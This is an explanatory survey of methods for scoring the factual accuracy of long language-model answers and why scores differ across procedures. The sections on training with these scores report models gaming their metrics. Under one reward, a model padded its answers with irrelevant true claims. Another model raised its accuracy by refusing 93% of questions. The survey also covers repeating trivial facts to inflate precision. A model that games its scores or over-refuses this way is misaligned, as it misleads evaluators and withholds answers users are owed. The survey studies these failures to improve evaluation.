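A new generation of models usually changes several things at once, including the training data, the training method and how readily the model declines to answer. Company reports therefore measure progress from one product to the next but give little indication of what caused it.

In August 2025, OpenAI published results for seven models on LongFact and FActScore prompts. The scores are claim-level error rates, with o3 as the grader. The first three columns of the table show results without browser access, and the last column shows results with it.

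| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore prompts | FActScore prompts, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.1% |

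OpenAI's chart for the tests without browsing identifies the models only through a legend. A labelled table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) has similar values for o3, o4-mini and the three GPT-5 reasoning models, which confirms those rows. The table leaves out GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, so only the order of the legend identifies their values. The table's figures for FActScore prompts, 2.8% for GPT-5 and 23.5% for o3, differ slightly from the chart's, so a difference of about one point between models means little.

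The biography error rates of about 42% for ChatGPT in 2023 and 5.6% for GPT-4o are not directly comparable. Min and colleagues counted every claim that Wikipedia did not support as an error, whereas OpenAI's grader searched the web and could mark a claim as unsure instead of false. The OpenAI figures are useful mainly for comparing models with each other.

Factual accuracy has not improved steadily across model generations. OpenAI released o3 after GPT-4o, yet o3's error rate on FActScore prompts was more than four times as high, even though o3 was grading its own answers. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason, since OpenAI reports that o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 44% for GPT-4o, both without web access. More likely, o3 offered more details it was unsure of when it had room to write at length. The number of claims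 per answer would help to settle the question, but OpenAI did not publish it.

Among the smaller reasoning models, the error rate on FActScore prompts without browsing fell from 37.7% for o4-mini to 3.7% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. But the newer model showed no more knowledge on SimpleQA, where it answered 22% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 24%. Its share of wrong answers was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined about half the questions and o4-mini declined almost none. If it was equally cautious in biographies, much of the tenfold improvement on FActScore prompts came from leaving out doubtful claims. A claim-level error rate doesn't distinguish this from knowing more facts.

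Among the non-reasoning models, gpt-5-main did slightly worse on these prompts than GPT-4o, which it replaced. But OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on.

Within a generation, larger models still made fewer errors, mostly on biographies. In OpenAI's table, error rates on FActScore prompts, which ask for biographies, were 2.8% for GPT-5, 3.5% for the mini version and 7.3% for nano. GPT-4.1 had 6.7% and its mini version 10.9%. On LongFact's concept prompts, the three GPT-5 sizes had error rates of 1.0%, 0.7% and 1.0%, so a larger model had almost no room to do better.

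Browsing changed the results more than size did. With a browser, o4-mini's error rate on FActScore prompts fell from 37.7% to 5.1%, slightly below o3's, and in OpenAI's results gpt-5-thinking-mini matched the full model on those prompts. Browsing makes the test depend on finding and reading sources rather than on memory, and the smaller models were nearly as good at that as the larger ones. On concept prompts, however, o4-mini's error rate rose with browsing, from 2.3% to 3.1%.

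xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, has also used biographies to show progress. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a test on 500 biography questions in which models could search the web but did not reason at length before answering. According to VentureBeat, the result was 2.97% for Grok 4.1, down from 9.89%. xAI calls this number "FActScore" and notes that lower is better, so it is an error rate, the reverse of the original score. The earlier model was Grok 4 Fast, and xAI doesn't give the size of either, so the fall says nothing about scale. On a sample of real user questions, the error rate fell from 12.09% to 4.22%.

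By August 2026, xAI was reporting results on an internal set of information-seeking questions instead of FActScore or LongFact. According to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Grok 4.6, which xAI calls its most capable model to date, had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on these questions, compared with 0.98% for the older Grok 4.5. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 within the same family, so a difference in size is unlikely to explain the increase. xAI doesn't give the number of questions, and if the set is small, the increase could be due to chance.

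## How the scores change when the procedure changes

Researchers can also score the same answers in different ways. Every step of the procedure involves a choice, starting with what to extract as a claim. In one 2026 comparison, several of these choices changed the scores more than retraining the model did.

### What counts as a claim

SAFE borrows FActScore's extraction prompt, which turns everything in an answer into claims. Song and colleagues considered this a mistake outside biographies and designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with the details of time, place or identity needed to identify it. VeriScore processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace "his" or "the film" with a name straight away.

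They ran both extractors on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources, and three raters chose the better list of claims for each text. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. SAFE's lists contained private matters ("My grandpa assembled a TV"), trivia ("3.2 is a number") and overlapping claims. For example, SAFE split a description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the description is accurate, it counts as four supported claims despite giving very little information, and the answer loses three of them if the house isn't a museum.

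However, the comparison's design favoured VeriScore. Song and colleagues asked raters to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. Some of the texts were short stories and personal anecdotes from Reddit, which SAFE was not meant to score. To save time and money, they also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivia. Still, the raters preferred VeriScore's lists for biographies too.

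Extractors also differ in how many claims they find. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method. In the *ElementCheck* tests (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), SAFE checked 94 claims per answer and VeriScore checked 34 on the same answers. These differences directly affect F1@K, which compares the number of supported claims with K. Suppose 75% of the claims are supported either way and K is 64. The answer scores 0.86 if the extractor finds 94 claims and 0.52 if it finds 34, so a K chosen for one extractor doesn't suit another.

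### Small claims and lost context

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting an answer into claims. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. An extractor could split this into one claim per state, or keep splitting until it reached "California exists". They cite earlier studies in which smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking, and they do not include claim size in their criteria for good extraction.

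Small claims can also lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. A claim with only the number omits the year and the exclusion, so a grader may compare it with the wrong figure. VeriScore keeps the statement whole, but a wrong year then makes the entire claim unsupported. TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the core statement as separate qualifiers. The grader sees all three parts together and marks any that are wrong, and each part counts as one unit in the score. If only the year were wrong, the answer would get two units out of three.

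Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 human study. Depending on which of five graders was used, TriQua's score for a biography differed from the human score by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the test may favour TriQua because the human scores, like TriQua's, count small facts one by one.

Checking a claim whole sometimes works better than splitting it. On a set of short claims that came with their evidence, one grader scored slightly higher when it checked each claim whole than when it used TriQua (an F1 of 86.2 against 85.9). The difference was larger for a smaller grader (87.6 against 83.5). Because the test required no searching, it can't show whether smaller claims make better search queries.

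ElementCheck adapts how it checks each sentence. A grader lists the people, places, dates and other entities in the sentence and links the ones that it explicitly connects. If the links join all the entities into one network, with no two more than three links apart, the grader checks the whole sentence. Otherwise, the grader checks each linked pair, rewrites the unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

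Wang and colleagues compared methods on 2,468 sentences using balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight however common it is. ElementCheck and VeriScore performed about equally well at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones, scoring 73.8% and 74.4%. ElementCheck did better, 57.1% to 51.8%, at sorting sentences into supported, refuted and unsettled. Separating refuted sentences from unsettled ones would make the "unsupported" label less ambiguous.

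Smaller units do have an advantage in a related task. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) estimated how unsure a model was by giving it the same prompt several times and measuring how well the answers agreed. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, but this method uses no outside source, so the result may not carry over to fact-checking.

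### The same answers, scored several ways

Amatya and colleagues tested several scoring choices on the same set of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five retrained versions of it. The prompts were FActScore's biography prompts and Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions. VeriScore provided the baseline scores.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
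| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points and the order of the models changes |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1@K for the original model's biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them zero | One version's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows leave out one retrained version that wrote almost nothing.

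Switching from the web to Wikipedia cut the original model's precision from 35% to 14%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and very few others. Huang and Chen saw much less change when they replaced Google with Wikipedia, but they searched the whole encyclopedia rather than one article.

Both values of K in the table are median claim counts. The 29 came from one model scored alone. The 5 came from a group of twelve that included several versions trained to give one-sentence answers, which lowered the median.

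Repeating the same procedure also changes the results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate check with SAFE, two evaluations of one model on 64 prompts gave scores 1.5 points apart, so a difference of that size between two models could be noise.

For the human audit, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they had both labelled. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims where they agreed, but that figure leaves out the hardest cases. It matched one researcher on 80% of claims and the other on 75%. Its errors were mostly wrongful rejections. The researchers agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its precision scores are probably too low.

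The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators judged 99% of the claims it kept to be relevant, but only 55% of the claims it removed to be irrelevant, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is smaller than it appears in the table.

### Two scores for one model

Amatya and colleagues measured a precision of 35.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FActScore's biography prompts, while Chakrabarti measured 76.2%. Their methods differ in almost every part.

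| | Amatya and colleagues | Chakrabarti |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 490 | 64 |
| Grader | VeriScore, with ten search results per claim | Claude, with its own web searches |
| Claims the grader can't settle | Count as unsupported | Left out |
| Claims per answer | About 28 | Not published for this model; 4.5 to 8.3 for Qwen3 models |
| How the model picks words | Always the likeliest | At random, in proportion to probability |

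How unsettled claims are handled could change the score a great deal. In Song and colleagues' human check of 320 claims, the supported share is 55% if unsettled claims count against the model and 95% if they are left out. The effect was probably smaller in Chakrabarti's study because, at least for WildHallucinations, Claude marked claims missing from the source as unsupported, so "indecisive" seems to have covered fewer kinds of claims.

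Another likely cause of the gap is that VeriScore wrongly rejects some claims. If the audit's error rates applied to these biographies, the true figure would be about 57% (0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35), which would close roughly half the gap. This is a rough estimate, because the audit mixed two kinds of prompt and its error rates come only from claims on which both annotators agreed.

Length probably contributed too. Chakrabarti estimates that about 10% of this model's claims are unsupported at the start of a biography and about 29% at the end. If Llama's answers were as short as Qwen3's, they may have stopped before the obscure details that a 28-claim biography includes. The random choice of words should have had the opposite effect, since it tends to make answers less accurate.

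FactGRPO's developers, whose training method was one of those Amatya and colleagues tested, also got a low score with VeriScore, reporting 25.9% for the same model. Claude may also have been too lenient. Neither study used the other's procedure, so we don't know exactly how much each difference affected the scores.

### Training models on the scores

Some developers use factuality scores as a training signal, which rewards a model for exploiting any weakness in the scores. Amatya and colleagues retested five such methods. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO reward supported claims in long answers, while KnowRL and FAITH are built around short questions with known answers. Published results had shown improvements for all five, but none produced a substantial gain when Amatya and colleagues applied each to the same 8B model and used the same tests.

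FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, because its biographies averaged three words, but its F1@K was about 0.04. FactGRPO raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 after irrelevant claims were removed. This gain was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23, the median after one more model was added to the group.

The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A supported claim counts whether or not it answers the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This earned 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. These answers come from a first run without the reward's relevance term, but adding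 that term, worth at most 0.1, made no measurable difference.

The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant claims, but the study doesn't show that training made them more common. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers, where the highest was 46%.

KnowRL shows how a score that ignores refusals, as FActScore does, can rise even as a model gives fewer correct answers. The new test confirmed its published gain on SimpleQA, with accuracy on the questions the model answered rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But after training, the model refused 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

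More encouragingly, on 190 LongFact-style prompts, FactAlign's published model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. SAFE supplied the training signal and also scored this test, so an independent check would be more convincing.

The negative results are limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the 8B model, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They also gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training, so their result can't rule out the gain its developers reported, a rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%.

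### Padding, and true claims that mislead

A model can raise its factual precision by repeating obvious facts, even without special training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. When they asked ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words, it replied that he is a professional footballer, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. Models trained to write this way can easily exceed 80% precision without conveying any substantial knowledge.

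F1@K doesn't prevent a model from raising its score by repeating facts, because each repetition counts towards K. SAFE's relevance check could remove digressions about garden design, but it would keep repeated facts about the right person because they are still relevant.

CORE filters the claims before the grader checks them. It gives each claim c a weight based on how surprising it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

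H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from them has a weight near zero. The program then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. This also stops a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the answer gives one true claim out of two, a score of 50%. CORE can instead keep the combined claim, which is false and scores 0.

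Claims that are each true and informative can still combine into a false account. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, which says he was born in 1936 and had died by 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death is that of an American football figure with the same name. The man described never existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

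Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against a single person's page. When human annotators scored two open models, the D-FActScores were 8% to 16% lower than the FActScores. Chiang and Lee made the test deliberately hard by choosing 500 names that several people share and giving the models passages that could be about any of them. FActScore's own prompts avoid ambiguous names, so the problem should be rarer there.

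The order of events can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces DoveScore, which checks the sequence of events in addition to each fact. Omissions are harder to catch. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes how true facts from a news article can mislead when caveats or counterevidence are left out. Factual precision does not penalize these omissions.

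### Rankings are more stable than scores

Rankings of models change less than the scores themselves. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the original extractor and grader with open models, every score fell, but the order of the ten models exactly matched the order from one of the two original graders. The other original grader had put ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4, so the top two places still depended on the grader. These models were also fairly easy to rank, because their new scores were spread from 9% to 50%.

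The comparison by Liu and colleagues offers some support at the level of single answers. Three ways of splitting the 2023 biographies, including VeriScore's, all gave scores that correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.91.

Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, the original model, FLAME and FactGRPO scored within 1.3 points of each other on biographies when VeriScore searched the web, and their order changed when it used Wikipedia instead. KnowRL scored seven points below the original model with web search, and was significantly behind with either source.
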